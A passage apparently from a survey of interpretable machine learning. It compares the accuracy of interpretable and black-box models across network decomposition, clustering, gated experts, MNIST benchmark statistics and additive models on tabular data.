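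The modules work well together when they come from the same network. Pan and Rajan compared each pair of digit modules with a new network trained on just those two digits, and the modules were at least as accurate for 36 of the 45 pairs. Modules from different networks did much worse. Adding modules for the letters A and B to the ten digit modules gave a 12-symbol recogniser that was 83.40% accurate, while a network trained from scratch on the same symbols reached 91.45%. Pairing the module for 3 with the module for D gave 54.8%, compared with 99.5% for a trained network. The module for 3 came from a network trained to tell 3s from other digits, with no examples of D, so its "not 3" means "some other digit". A user couldn't tell this from the module's form.

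Replacing a faulty part can still be useful. Pan and Rajan trained a network on 6,000 images of most digits but only 500 of the digit 5. They then divided it into modules and replaced the module for 5 with one from another network, without needing to understand how either worked. Accuracy rose from 96.82% to 98.66%.

The later *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (2021) found an accuracy loss of 1.77 points on small colour photographs. So dividing a trained network seems to lower accuracy by between zero and about 2 points. Engineers can test and swap the resulting modules, but the division does little to explain why the network classified an image as a 7, because the module for 7 is still a network of weighted sums over 784 pixels.

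### Equal accuracy can hide changed answers

Suppose a network misreads 150 of 10,000 digits, and the modules cut from it get 120 of those right but misread 120 others. Both are 98.5% accurate, yet 240 answers have changed. An engineer who had tested the original network could not assume that the results still held for the modules.

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, argue that such changes are most likely near a *decision boundary*, where a tiny change to the input would change the label. A 4 whose top is almost closed lies near the boundary between 4 and 9. To find such inputs, they use the network's *margin*, which is its highest score minus its second-highest. They take the fifth of the inputs with the smallest margins and calculate

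disagreement = share of these inputs that the original and the decomposed model label differently

In the invented example, if all 240 changed answers were among the 2,000 images with the smallest margins, the disagreement would be 12%.

Low disagreement is not enough, since ten copies of the whole network would agree with it perfectly. Lee and colleagues therefore also measure how far any two parts overlap:

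overlap = units that both parts use ÷ units that at least one of them uses

In these experiments, they count a decomposition as genuine if disagreement is at most 10% after allowing for sampling error, no two parts overlap by more than 0.5, and every part is at least 30% smaller than the original network.

To look for parts that meet the standard, they freeze the network's weights and learn a *mask* for each class, which switches off about half the units. They train the masks partly on artificial inputs very close to a boundary. To make these, a program takes two inputs with different labels, checks the label of the point halfway between them, and pairs that point with whichever input has a different label from it. It repeats this with each new pair, halving the distance every time.

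Only one combination of network and task passed, a small language model called BERT that sorted texts into the 14 categories of a collection called DBPedia. The table compares it with a failure on news stories and with two versions of Wanda, an existing method for shrinking networks:

| Task and method | Disagreement | Largest overlap | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia, learned masks | 5.2% | 0.36 | Yes |
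| News stories, learned masks | 21.3% | 0.40 | No |
| DBPedia, Wanda removing single weights | 1.0% | 0.99 | No |
| DBPedia, Wanda removing whole units | 38.0% | 0.99 | No |

Removing single weights kept nearly all the answers, but the 14 "parts" were almost identical networks. Judged by accuracy alone, this would have looked like the best of the four decompositions. Even in the combination that passed, the part for one of the 14 categories was weak. Its own decisions near the boundary differed from the original network's 51% of the time. The other parts made up for this, but reusing that part elsewhere would be a problem.

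Both image networks failed on CIFAR-10, the collection of small colour photographs. Whenever Lee and colleagues reduced either the disagreement or the overlap, the other rose. They suggest that image networks spread information about each class across many shared units, so separating the classes damages them, and they describe "intrinsic barriers" in many visual tasks. Two networks and one collection of photographs are too little evidence for such a broad claim. Because the weights were frozen, the experiments cannot rule out that another method, or some retraining, would have produced acceptable parts. The case for language is also weak, with one success and one failure.

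Lee and colleagues did not test digit networks, but Pan and Rajan's figures allow a partial check. The network that lost 2.14 points must have changed at least 214 answers. If all of those were among the 2,000 images with the smallest margins, the disagreement on those images would be at least 10.7%, just over the limit. Pan and Rajan also measured overlap, comparing weights instead of units. The average overlap between modules was above 0.5 for two of the four digit networks.

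The standard measures loyalty to the original network, not accuracy, so a decomposed model could fail it by correcting the original's mistakes.

### Training a network to form clusters

If ordinary networks spread each class over shared units, an engineer could try to prevent this during training. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) found that the units of a trained network usually divide more clearly into strongly connected groups than those of an untrained one. It also found that training methods that encourage this grouping reduce accuracy very little.

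Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, went on to ask whether the groups help anyone understand the network. They assign the units of a layer to clusters and define *clusterability* as

*C* = sum of squared weights within clusters ÷ sum of all squared weights

A layer might have two clusters, each with one input and one output. If the weights within the clusters are both 3 and the weights between them are both 1, *C* is 18/20, or 0.9. Weights unrelated to the clusters would give about 0.5. When Golechha and colleagues searched for two clusters in an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, the highest clusterability they found was about 0.6, so the two clusters were still strongly connected to each other.

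They then rewarded clusterability during training:

loss = classification loss − λ*C*

The number λ sets how strongly training favours separate clusters, and they mostly set it to 40. They divided each layer into four equal blocks of neighbouring units before training began, so any meaning the blocks had could only come from training.

Accuracy held up well on the small image networks. Golechha and colleagues report no drop in overall performance, and their clustered CIFAR-10 network was more than 95% accurate on every label. That figure probably describes the training images, since a network with one convolutional layer normally does much worse on new photographs. A language model they trained on chemistry questions also did worse with clusters than without, which is an exception to their claim of no loss.

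The clearest benefit of clustering was smaller *circuits*. A circuit is the part of the network needed to recognise one label. To measure it, a program repeatedly deletes connections that do not contribute to recognising that label, then counts the remaining parameters. On CIFAR-10, circuits in the ordinary network had on average 61% more parameters than those in the clustered one, and the results on MNIST were similar. The connections between clusters are too small a share of the network for their removal to explain this difference, so training must have rearranged the rest as well.

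A smaller circuit is easier to search, but a person can't necessarily understand it. Golechha and colleagues therefore also tested whether each cluster had a distinct function. They switched off every cluster but one to see whether that cluster was enough to recognise a label, then switched off only that cluster to see whether recognising the label depended on it. One cluster was both sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks. Another was good at recognising ships and also helped with aeroplanes and birds, perhaps because all three have a pointed front.

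Ordinary networks show the same specialisation, so this result is not encouraging. When the researchers cut an ordinary CIFAR-10 network into four arbitrary blocks, those blocks also specialised in certain labels. The researchers conclude that training for separate clusters did not bring the interpretability gains they had expected, and suggest that they may have divided the network at the wrong scale.

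Separating the clusters also restricts what a network can compute. The researchers estimate that the number of nearly perpendicular directions in a layer of *n* units, each of which could represent a feature, grows roughly as *e*ⁿ. Dividing the layer into *k* equal clusters reduces this to about *k* times *e* to the power *n*/*k*. That could raise approximation error on a hard task, but the networks evidently had more than enough capacity for the small image tasks.

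### Gates that divide the digits badly

In a mixture of experts like Elazar and Taylor's, the parts are separate from the start, and a router, or *gate*, sends each image to an expert. If the gate sent 7s and 8s to one expert and 0s and 1s to another, an engineer could trace a mistake to one of the parts. The error would be in the gate if a 7 went to the expert for 0s and 1s, and in the expert for 7s and 8s if that expert labelled a 7 as an 8.

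Krishnamurthy and Watkins, in *Interpretability in Gated Modular Neural Networks*, tested whether training produces a division like this. On an artificial problem with six clumps of points on a plane, two experts learned to handle separate sets of clumps. Even there, only one of the four training methods they tried divided the points cleanly every time.

That method failed on MNIST. Krishnamurthy and Watkins trained a gate and five experts together on about 10,000 digits. The finished model classified digits well, but it used only three of the experts and sent most images to one of them. It split the 7s and the 9s between two experts. They then mixed six digits with six kinds of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, expecting the gate to separate the digits from the clothing, but one expert ended up with both sandals and 4s.

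The clean division may work less well, which would explain why training didn't produce it. To test this, the researchers imposed one. They paired the digits as 0 and 1, 2 and 5, 3 and 4, 6 and 9, and 7 and 8, putting digits that networks often confuse, such as 4 and 9, in different pairs. They trained one expert on each pair, froze the experts, and trained a gate to choose among them. The gate learned to send nearly every digit to the right expert.

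Next they froze that gate and trained five new experts with it, and did the same with a gate from the messy division. Over five runs on MNIST, the clean division had lower error and trained faster. It also had lower error on the mixture of digits and clothing. So the interpretable division was more accurate, but ordinary training had not produced it. Similarly, training Frosst and Hinton's soft trees on the labels alone missed a better tree of the same form.

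This result compares two gated networks, so it does not show how a gated network compares with an undivided one. The clean division also explains less than it seems to, because much of the recognition happens in the gate. To send every 2 and 5 to the same expert, the gate must already be able to tell them from the other eight digits, which leaves the expert only two digits to choose between. The gate is a convolutional network like the experts, so an engineer can tell which network made a mistake but not why.

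### A flower recogniser made from petals and disks

People can also decide what every part should detect before training. Concept bottleneck models do this with named concepts, but one network usually predicts all of them. In 2024, Épiphanie Gédéon and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie built a prototype with a separate small network for each part, as a first test of their proposal to build AI systems largely from readable code.

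They proposed a graph to describe how features combine, such as a window, a car body and wheels making a car. They asked the language model Claude to extend such a graph as it processed more training images, and used an existing network to cut photographs into segments. For the prototype they chose one kind of flower from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One network detected petals and another disks, the round centres of the flowers. A third network, built on those two, recognised flower heads with 85% accuracy.

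The full model had to decide whether a photograph showed this kind of flower. Half the test photographs did, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The model was 76% accurate, 16 points below the 92% accuracy of a network trained *end to end*, meaning all at once on the final labels.

The sizes of the networks are less certain. A reader commenting on the proposal quoted an earlier score of 79% and asked whether a stated limit of "1000 parameters" should have been 1,000 neurons. The current text gives a score of 76% and fewer than 1,000 parameters for each network in the prototype, but another passage still gives the limit as 1,000 neurons. One neuron can have hundreds of parameters, so the two limits are very different. The limit also applies to each of the prototype's networks separately, while the end-to-end model was a single network of about 1,000 parameters.

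This design will probably lose some accuracy. If a flower counts only when two detectors both find their part, and each independently succeeds 90% of the time, both succeed only 81% of the time. End-to-end training can adjust the early layers to suit the later ones, but a detector trained separately on petals gets no such correction. The end-to-end network could also use anything else in the photograph, such as leaves or grass, so some of its extra accuracy might come from backgrounds, which an engineer would not want it to rely on.

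The 16-point gap is between one set of detectors and one ordinary network, on one kind of flower, so it doesn't show that building from parts must lower accuracy. Better petal detectors or a different list of parts might close much of the gap. A fairer test, closer to the ablation comparisons on digits, would build the same arrangement of layers twice, once with the parts trained separately and once with them trained together.

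A model built from the right parts can also lose almost no accuracy, as in Debot and Marra's addition task, where the sum depends only on the two digits. Petals and disks do not fully determine whether a photograph shows a particular flower.

The prototype is equally weak evidence that the approach would work on a larger scale. It separated one class from everything else, while ImageNet has many classes, and the graph of features kept growing in proportion to the number of images Claude examined. Gédéon and Segerie hope that Claude could tidy the graph periodically. They also point to Stockfish, a chess program that played better than any human even before it used deep learning. Its developers improved it greatly over the years while its code stayed about the same length. But chess has exact rules that a programmer can write down, and nobody has such rules for what a petal looks like. Gédéon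 and Segerie leave open whether a modular system can match a densely connected network.

### Do readable parts make a readable whole?

John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, argues that even an accurate recogniser built from parts that a person could understand might be opaque as a whole. He writes that "Composing interpretable pieces does not necessarily yield an interpretable system." For example, he understands how a transistor works, how to wire transistors into a processor, how to write programs for that processor, and how to code and train a neural network in such a program. He therefore understands every piece of a trained network and how the pieces connect, but not what the network is doing.

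He adds that the problem gets worse as the pieces get smaller and more numerous. Some researchers have suggested hiring ten thousand people, each to interpret one small piece of a network. Wentworth replies that somebody would still have to work out what the pieces do together, which is the hard part. Checking that every logic gate in a computer works properly would do almost nothing to stop the computer from running a harmful program.

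Digit recognisers bear him out, from the network of 384,000 simple logic gates to the prototype that showed a 0 but favoured "other".

One reader replied that supporters of building from parts would not disagree, because they claim only that engineers can choose combinations of understandable parts that are themselves understandable, as engineers do all the time. On this view, people already know how to make enormously complicated systems that remain interpretable, and doing the same for AI is mainly a matter of organising a large enough engineering project. Another reader argued that people understand such systems only in outline, which is not enough for solid guarantees and causes serious problems in practice.

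Wentworth denies that readable parts *guarantee* a readable whole, and the first reply is only that a readable whole is possible, so the two views are compatible. Whether readable parts make a readable whole probably depends on how they connect. According to a further comment, which Wentworth called a good description of his view, a large system of safe parts is more likely to be safe if the parts have clean interfaces and few unexpected interactions. The same seems to hold for understanding. In the addition task, only two digits pass between the parts, and a person can check them. In Pan and Rajan's 12-symbol recogniser, the modules pass on probabilities that come from different networks and do not mean quite the same thing, and accuracy fell by 8 points.

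The first reader worried instead that an opaque system of equal power might be much easier to build. If so, interpretable systems would take more work but would not necessarily be less accurate once finished. But if an experiment gave both kinds of model the same few weeks of effort, the interpretable one would appear less accurate because it would be further from finished.

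## How much a digit benchmark can show

A measured accuracy gap can mislead because of the test set as well as unequal effort. MNIST has only 10,000 test images, good models misread fewer than 100 of them, and researchers have reported scores on the same images since the 1990s. Some gaps between digit models are too small to show which model is better, though others are far too large to be luck.

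### Margins of error and paired tests

A test set is a sample of all the digits people might write, so a model's score depends partly on which digits are in it. If a model has a probability *p* of misreading an image, its number of errors on *n* images has a standard error of

√(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*))

The prototype network that Li and colleagues trained was 99.22% accurate, so it made 78 errors in 10,000. The standard error, which measures how much this count typically varies from one sample to the next, is about 9. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side, from roughly 60 to 96 errors.

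The same network with an ordinary layer in place of the prototypes made 76 errors, two fewer than the prototype network. A gap this small is no evidence that the prototypes reduced accuracy, and only weak evidence that they didn't. If the two counts are independent, the gap has a standard error of about 12, and its 95% interval runs from 22 fewer errors for the prototype network to 26 more. An extra 26 errors would be about a third more than the ordinary network made.

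That calculation is too cautious, because both networks read the same images and an ambiguous 4 is likely to defeat both of them. A paired test uses only the images that exactly one of the two models misreads. If the models are equally accurate, each of these images is as likely to count against one model as against the other, like the toss of a coin. Suppose only the first model misreads *a* images and only the second misreads *b*. By the rule that Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, give, we can be 95% confident that the first model is worse when

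*a* − *b* ≥ 1.7 × √(*a* + *b*)

This is a form of McNemar's test. In Yadav and Bottou's example, one model misreads 200 of 10,000 images and another misreads 170, with 160 errors in common. That leaves 40 images that only the first model misreads and 10 that only the second does. The difference of 30 is well above the threshold of 12. Without the pairing, the same difference would be only 1.6 standard errors, which is unconvincing.

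The two-image gap fails this test no matter which images each network misread. The threshold is lowest if the prototype network misread the same 76 images as the other network plus two more, and even then it is 2.4. By contrast, the soft decision tree that Frosst and Hinton trained on labels made 555 errors, 476 more than the 79 their convolutional network made. Even if the two models had no errors in common, the threshold would be only 43, so chance cannot explain that gap.

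Between these extremes, the answer depends on which images each model misread. For two models with about 80 errors each, this applies to gaps of roughly 5 to 20 images. One of Batra's concept bottleneck models made about eight more errors than the black box on 4,000 images. That would be fairly good evidence of a difference if the models disagreed on fewer than 20 images, but not if they disagreed on 100. Papers often omit the results needed to check this. Li and colleagues give only overall accuracies, as do Frosst and Hinton.

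These margins are probably a little too narrow, because they assume that errors on different images are independent. Yadav and Bottou traced the test digits back to their writers. Half the digits come from 250 students, who wrote about 20 each, so one student with an odd way of writing 4s could cause several errors. The other half come from only 48 Census Bureau employees, whose neat digits account for few of the errors. Differences between good models therefore depend mostly on the students' roughly 5,000 images.

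The paired test also doesn't account for luck in training. A network trained again from a different random start will make somewhat different errors, so researchers need to repeat the training. *Interpretable Mesomorphic Networks for Tabular Data* (2023) does this for a network that produces a separate linear model for each image. Over five runs on the CIFAR-10 photographs, the interpretable version was 87.49 ± 1.73% accurate and the ordinary network 88.76 ± 1.50%. The paper correctly calls the difference statistically insignificant, but that doesn't show the two are equally accurate. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the 95% interval for the ordinary network's advantage runs from about −1 to 3.6 points, so the interpretable version could still be 3 points worse.

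### Percentage points near the ceiling

A fall in accuracy of 0.8 percentage points, from 99.2% to 98.4%, doubles the errors from 80 to 160 in 10,000 digits. The same fall from 60% to 59.2% would add only 2% to the errors. If errors are independent, a machine that reads single digits with 99.2% accuracy gets 3.9% of five-digit ZIP codes wrong, compared with 7.7% for a machine with 98.4% accuracy.

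*Interpretability-Aware Vision Transformer* (2023) shows how a percentage summary can hide this. It trains a large image network together with a second part that learns to explain the network's predictions, and compares the result with an ordinary network of the same type.

| Images | Ordinary network | Interpretable version | Gap in points | Errors multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.93% | 97.51% | 1.42 | 2.3 |
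| STL10 | 99.31% | 97.73% | 1.58 | 3.3 |
| Dogs and cats | 99.72% | 98.82% | 0.90 | 4.2 |
| CelebA faces | 96.87% | 96.16% | 0.71 | 1.2 |

The paper divides each accuracy by the ordinary network's, finds an average drop of 1.16%, and calls it nonsubstantial. But errors more than doubled on three of the four collections. The dogs and cats have one of the smaller gaps in percentage points but by far the largest proportional increase in errors. Ratios can also mislead, since going from two errors to four is a doubling too. It is safest to report the number of errors and the number of test images.

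### Wrong labels and reused test images

Some of a model's apparent errors are mistakes in the labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets. They showed flagged examples to five people each and counted a label as wrong if fewer than three agreed with it. On MNIST, the algorithm flagged 100 test images and people rejected the labels of 15, or 0.15% of the test set. The rate was 0.54% for CIFAR-10 and 5.83% for ImageNet. The true figure for MNIST may be higher, since nobody checked the other 9,900 images.

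Fifteen wrong labels hardly affect a gap of 476 images, but they could account for nearly a fifth of the prototype network's 78 errors. The best model that Yadav and Bottou tested got 24 images wrong, an error rate of 0.24%. At that level, a slightly higher score may mean only that a model reproduced more of the wrong labels.

Northcutt and colleagues found that on mislabelled images in ImageNet and CIFAR-10, larger networks matched the original labels more often than smaller networks did, and the corrected labels less often. Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models on either full test set. But if the share of mislabelled images in ImageNet rose by 6 percentage points, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels. Noisy test labels can therefore exaggerate the advantage of a large black box over a smaller interpretable model.

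Other digits have no clearly right answer. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, had about six people relabel each of 3,045 MNIST images. The majority disagreed with the original label on about 3% of them, and the annotators were unanimous on only 60%. These rates don't apply to MNIST as a whole, because the researchers deliberately included many hard images. MNIST's labels record what the writer intended, and a digit meant as a 7 can look like a 1 to everyone else, so some of the disagreements aren't labelling mistakes in the usual sense.

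Reuse raises a different worry. If thousands of researchers keep whichever models score best on the same 10,000 images, they may end up with models that suit those images in particular. Yadav and Bottou found a way to check. MNIST's creators originally prepared 60,000 test images but released only 10,000, and the rest were lost. Yadav and Bottou worked out how the creators had cropped, shrunk and centred the original scans, and rebuilt the missing 50,000. Here are error rates for some of the models they trained on the usual training set:

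| Model | Usual 10,000 images | Rebuilt 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 (convolutional network) | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| ResNet-18 (convolutional network) | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| A network from an online MNIST challenge | 0.86% | 0.97% |
| Nearest neighbour | 2.95% | 3.19% |

Every model did slightly worse on previously unused images. Repeated use of the usual 10,000 test images may not fully explain this, because the error rate also rose for nearest neighbour, which has very little to tune. The usual images may be a slightly easier sample.

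The ranking of the models barely changed. Yadav and Bottou attribute this to comparing the models on the same images, since luck in the choice of images affects them all in much the same way. Their example with 200 and 170 errors would remain convincing even if it were one of 4,545 comparisons on the same test set. Two results in the table did reverse on the rebuilt images, but each had a margin of only four images on the usual test set, where VGG-11 beat ResNet-18 and LeNet-5 beat the challenge network.

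### What makes digits a special case

MNIST's creators made the digits much easier to read by scaling each one and centring it on a blank background. Models come to depend on this preparation. Yadav and Bottou found that a rounding error had left the average MNIST digit half a pixel off centre. When they trained models on correctly centred digits, the models did substantially worse on the standard test set.

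Digits on real forms are less tidy than MNIST's. *Random errors are not necessarily politically neutral* (2020), a study of errors in counting Australian votes, notes that voters don't always keep their digits inside the boxes on a ballot paper. It also warns against assuming that MNIST's best error rate, 0.18% at the time, would carry over to ballots. MNIST's careful centring particularly helps models that test single pixels, because each pixel then has a more consistent meaning across images.

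The images are also simple. On a measure of visual complexity in *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (2025), MNIST scores 0.163 and CIFAR-10 scores 0.701. CIFAR-100 has similar photographs and scores 0.695, but it has 100 classes and is much harder to classify than CIFAR-10. Difficulty therefore depends on the number of classes as well as the images. Having only ten classes also makes a model easier to interpret. A person can look through 15 prototypes in a few minutes, but a model for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, would need at least 1,000 prototypes if each class had its own.

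### Does the loss grow with difficulty?

Interpretable models might fall further behind black boxes as images get harder. Testing this requires comparing the same interpretable design with the same black box on several image collections. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (Formby, Wang and Smith, 2026) reports such comparisons. Its model produces a mask for each image and replaces the hidden regions with random noise. A ResNet-18 network then classifies what is left. The user can see which regions were enough for the prediction, but the classifier is still a black box.

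| Images | Ordinary ResNet-18 | With masks | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.22% | 68.02% | 2.20 |
| Lung CT scans | 71.95% | 71.22% | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.47% | 67.04% | 8.43 |
| Brain MRI scans | 88.16% | 86.02% | 2.14 |
| Abdominal and pelvic ultrasound | 95.80% | 95.24% | 0.56 |

The rows run from hardest to easiest for the ordinary network, but the gaps don't follow that order. The largest gap is on CIFAR-100, whose images are only 32 pixels wide. Formby and colleagues suggest that the loss shrinks with larger collections and sharper images. How much useful information the mask hides probably matters too. On CIFAR-100, the gap almost vanished when the researchers stopped requiring the mask to hide anything, but the masks then covered nothing, so they explained nothing. On ultrasound, the model could meet much of the requirement by hiding the black background, so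 the gap there is small partly because the requirement was easy to meet.

Other designs give conflicting results. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Optimising for Interpretability*, built networks whose output is an exact sum of contributions from each pixel, with weights that change from image to image. These were about as accurate as standard networks on CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, the researchers combined their layers with a conventional network, and accuracy fell from 76.1% to 71.4% as they made more of the network interpretable. But *OPAL* (2026) adds prototypes to nine convolutional networks and tests them on five datasets whose classes look very similar. The version with prototypes equalled or beat the same network without them in 39 of 45 comparisons, with an average gain of 2.94 points. This is a large gain for a change that restricts the network. The prototypes may reduce overfitting,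 or the shared training procedure may suit them better than the plain networks.

On this evidence, the loss in accuracy does not depend on the task's difficulty alone. It seems to depend more on whether the restriction removes something the task needs. Digits are a poor guide to that because recognizing them requires so little. None of these studies tests the same design on both MNIST and ImageNet. Matched results are also missing for some of the best-known digit models. Frosst and Hinton report that a distilled soft tree was 80.60% accurate on the game Connect 4, but don't give the accuracy of the network it was distilled from. Li and colleagues have no matching black box for their clothing pictures.

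Harder images do not automatically make a better test. In the study by Pavlovic and colleagues, LeNet beat a simple network with one hidden layer by 9 points on digits whose labels everyone agreed on, and by 16 points on disputed ones. The disputed digits separated the two networks more clearly, but their labels are also the least certain. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) finds that test sets built from images that models got wrong contain an unusually high share of wrong labels. If the prototype network's 78 errors on MNIST include all 15 known label mistakes, a test set made from those errors would have 19% of its labels wrong, compared with 0.15% in the full test set.

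A test can also be so hard that it can't rank models. Formby and colleagues tried ImageNet-A, 7,500 photographs chosen to confuse image networks. The ordinary network got 1.98% right and the masked one 2.09%, a gap of about eight images. A larger test set of ordinary difficulty, such as the rebuilt MNIST images, avoids both problems.

### Threes and eights

In *Hide&Seek* (August 2026), Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps used a digit test far too easy to rank methods by accuracy. They kept only the 3s and 8s from MNIST, with 11,172 images for training and 1,397 for testing, and compared five ways of finding the pixels that matter for a prediction. Three of the methods, including their own Hide&Seek, train one network to select pixels and another to classify the image from the selection. The other two, SHAP and LIME, explain a separately trained black-box model.

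All five classifiers were at least 99.1% accurate, so none made more than about 13 errors. The standard error at that accuracy is 3 to 4 images, so accuracy is almost no evidence of which method is best.

Ellinson and colleagues chose 3s and 8s because the two digits differ mainly in the arcs on the left, which close the loops of an 8, and a good explanation should highlight them. They marked the four most important patches of 3 by 3 pixels in each image. Only Hide&Seek and REAL-x, another method, consistently picked out the left arcs. The test is a sensible use of easy digits, but it relies on looking at examples, and nobody knows for certain which pixels a correct explanation should include.

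For a firmer test, the researchers invented data with 11 inputs, so they knew which ones determined each label. In three of the tasks, one input acted as a switch that controlled which of the others mattered. Hide&Seek typically identified the switch as important every time, while an older method, INVASE, did so about 51% of the time. INVASE replaces unselected inputs with zero, and its classifier can learn to treat that zero as a code for one position of the switch. The prediction is then still right, so a high accuracy score cannot reveal that the explanation omits an input that determined it. Formby and colleagues also train their mask and classifier together, so the shape of a mask might carry information about the regions it hides.

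### A checklist for comparisons

A reader can ask five questions of any claim that an interpretable model is, or isn't, less accurate.

- Did both models get equal tuning? The linear classifier of 1998 was 88% accurate on MNIST. *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (2025) trained two models with the same single layer of weights. One used the standard loss and the other used a loss that made the weights look like digits, and they scored 92.50% and 92.49%. Nearest neighbour has gone from 95% in 1998 to about 97% in Yadav and Bottou's tests. Comparing the 1998 figures with a modern network would overstate the gap by about 2 to 4.5 points.
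- Did both models learn from the same data? This includes distorted copies, centring and any labels supplied by another network. Test images must stay out of the training data, even with predicted labels, as they did not in one of Elazar's experiments.
- How many times did the researchers train each model? Several runs with different random starts, and the spread between them, are much more informative than the best score from each.
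- Is there a paired test? If not, the researchers can still publish a list of the images that each model misread, so that anyone else can do one. The number of errors should appear alongside the percentages.
- What does "interpretable" mean here, and how did the researchers measure it? They might count the rules or pictures a person has to read, test explanations on data with known answers, or state which steps remain opaque. Without such a measure, a tie in accuracy may only reflect a weak restriction.

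## Benchmarks on tables of named features

Digits are an awkward test for interpretable models because a single pixel means so little that nobody can judge a rule about, say, pixels 210 and 455. In a table, each row is a case, such as a patient or a loan applicant, and each column records a named property, such as age. An interpretable model can use these properties directly, without first learning useful features, and a doctor can judge whether a rule like "over 60 and a smoker" is sensible.

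Rudin expects simple and complex models to do about equally well on such tables, and adds that changing one method's settings often affects accuracy more than switching to another method. She suggests this is why machine learning researchers concentrate on images and speech, where the choice of method does make a difference. However, the results on Connect 4 and the Letter data show that meaningful columns do not guarantee a small accuracy gap.

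### Generalised additive models

A *generalised additive model* learns one curve for each column, reads a value off each curve, and adds the values up:

prediction = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

Here *x*₁ is the value in the first column, *f*₁ is that column's curve, and β₀ is the average prediction. If every curve is a straight line, this is an ordinary linear model. For a yes/no label, the function σ turns the total into a probability, as it does in a soft decision tree.

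As an invented example, suppose a model predicts how many bicycles people will rent in a given hour:

| Part of the model | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Average, β₀ | 190 |
| Hour: 8 a.m. | +141 |
| Temperature: 20 °C | +30 |
| Humidity: 80% | −25 |
| Prediction | 336 |

A person can check this prediction with three plots and one addition. However, each curve stays the same whatever the other columns contain. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) reports that, in a model fitted to real rental data, 8 a.m. adds 246 rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. A single curve for the hour has to average the two. With five working days a week, that gives about +141, which is 105 too low on working days and 263 too high on days off.

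Statisticians call it an *interaction* when the effect of one column depends on another. To capture this, a designer can add terms for pairs of columns, *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ), each a surface instead of a curve. A surface for hour and type of day can represent both rental patterns. The *explainable boosting machine*, a widely used additive model, builds its curves from many shallow decision trees and can add terms for the pairs that most reduce the remaining error.

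### Results on large collections of tables

The size of the accuracy gap depends on which interpretable model a researcher picks. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares 16 interpretable methods on 216 real tables. On the 137 tables with numerical outcomes, the explainable boosting machine ranked first. A group that included symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, ranked next, and linear models were near the bottom. On the 79 tables with yes/no labels, the explainable boosting machine led only slightly, and most of the other methods were hard to rank.

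That study includes no black boxes, so it cannot measure an accuracy gap. But it shows that using a linear model to represent all interpretable models will probably overstate the gap for numerical outcomes. When a single column closely tracked a numerical outcome, all the methods did about equally well. For yes/no labels, no measured property of a table reliably predicted which method would win, so an engineer has to try several.

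*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) summarises an earlier benchmark by Kruschel and colleagues that did include black boxes. It compared seven additive models, two classical interpretable methods and five black boxes, including random forests and neural networks, on 20 tables, half with yes/no labels and half with numerical outcomes. The additive models were about as accurate as the black boxes. However, 20 tables can easily miss a rare large loss of accuracy. If additive models did very badly on 5% of all tables, a random sample of 20 would have a 36% chance of containing none of them.

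Across 90 tables with yes/no labels, the best black box beat the best small model (a tree, rule set or weighted sum with at most seven parts) on about 69%. The difference was minor on most tables, but the black box was far ahead on a few and the small model was far ahead on a few others. The seven-part limit is strict, though, since an additive model with one curve per column would exceed it on any table with eight or more columns.

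Dimitriadis and colleagues tested a much less restricted model on 300 tables, with a curve for every column and a surface for every pair of columns. It ranked 7th of 32 methods on the 120 tables with two labels, 7th of 32 on the 80 with more than two, and 11th of 29 on the 100 with numerical outcomes. They place it in the top third throughout, although 11th of 29 is just outside the top third. However, they used the same settings for every table, while the competing methods were extensively tuned.

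Ranks do not show how much accuracy a model loses. A model that trailed ten others on every table would rank 11th whether the gap was 0.1 points or 10 points.

### Black boxes that do better

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, report the size of the difference in *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen case whose true label is "yes" a higher score than a randomly chosen case whose label is "no". Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. For example, suppose two borrowers who defaulted had risk scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and three who repaid had 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The borrower who defaulted has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83.

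| Model | AUC | Pairs in the wrong order, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Black boxes (average of four kinds) | 0.917 | 83 |
| Additive model without pair terms | 0.900 | 100 |
| Linear model | 0.883 | 117 |

The additive model puts about a fifth more pairs in the wrong order than the black boxes, but it closes half of the gap between the linear model and the black boxes, so the choice of interpretable model again matters a lot. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the remaining gap to interactions. The gap might be larger for someone who picked the best black box for each table, because 0.917 is an average over four kinds of black box. The benchmark is also small, with 13 real tables, only eight of which have the yes/no labels that AUC requires.

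Selbæk and Hammer tested how much of a black box's predictive power SHAP explanations capture. They turned the explanations into one curve per column and added the curves up to make predictions, which had an AUC of 0.895, slightly below the additive model's. They also proved that, when the columns are independent, the best additive summary of a black box leaves out exactly its interactions. Someone who keeps the black box for its extra accuracy and explains it with SHAP then gets better predictions, but the curves do not describe the part of the model responsible for the improvement.

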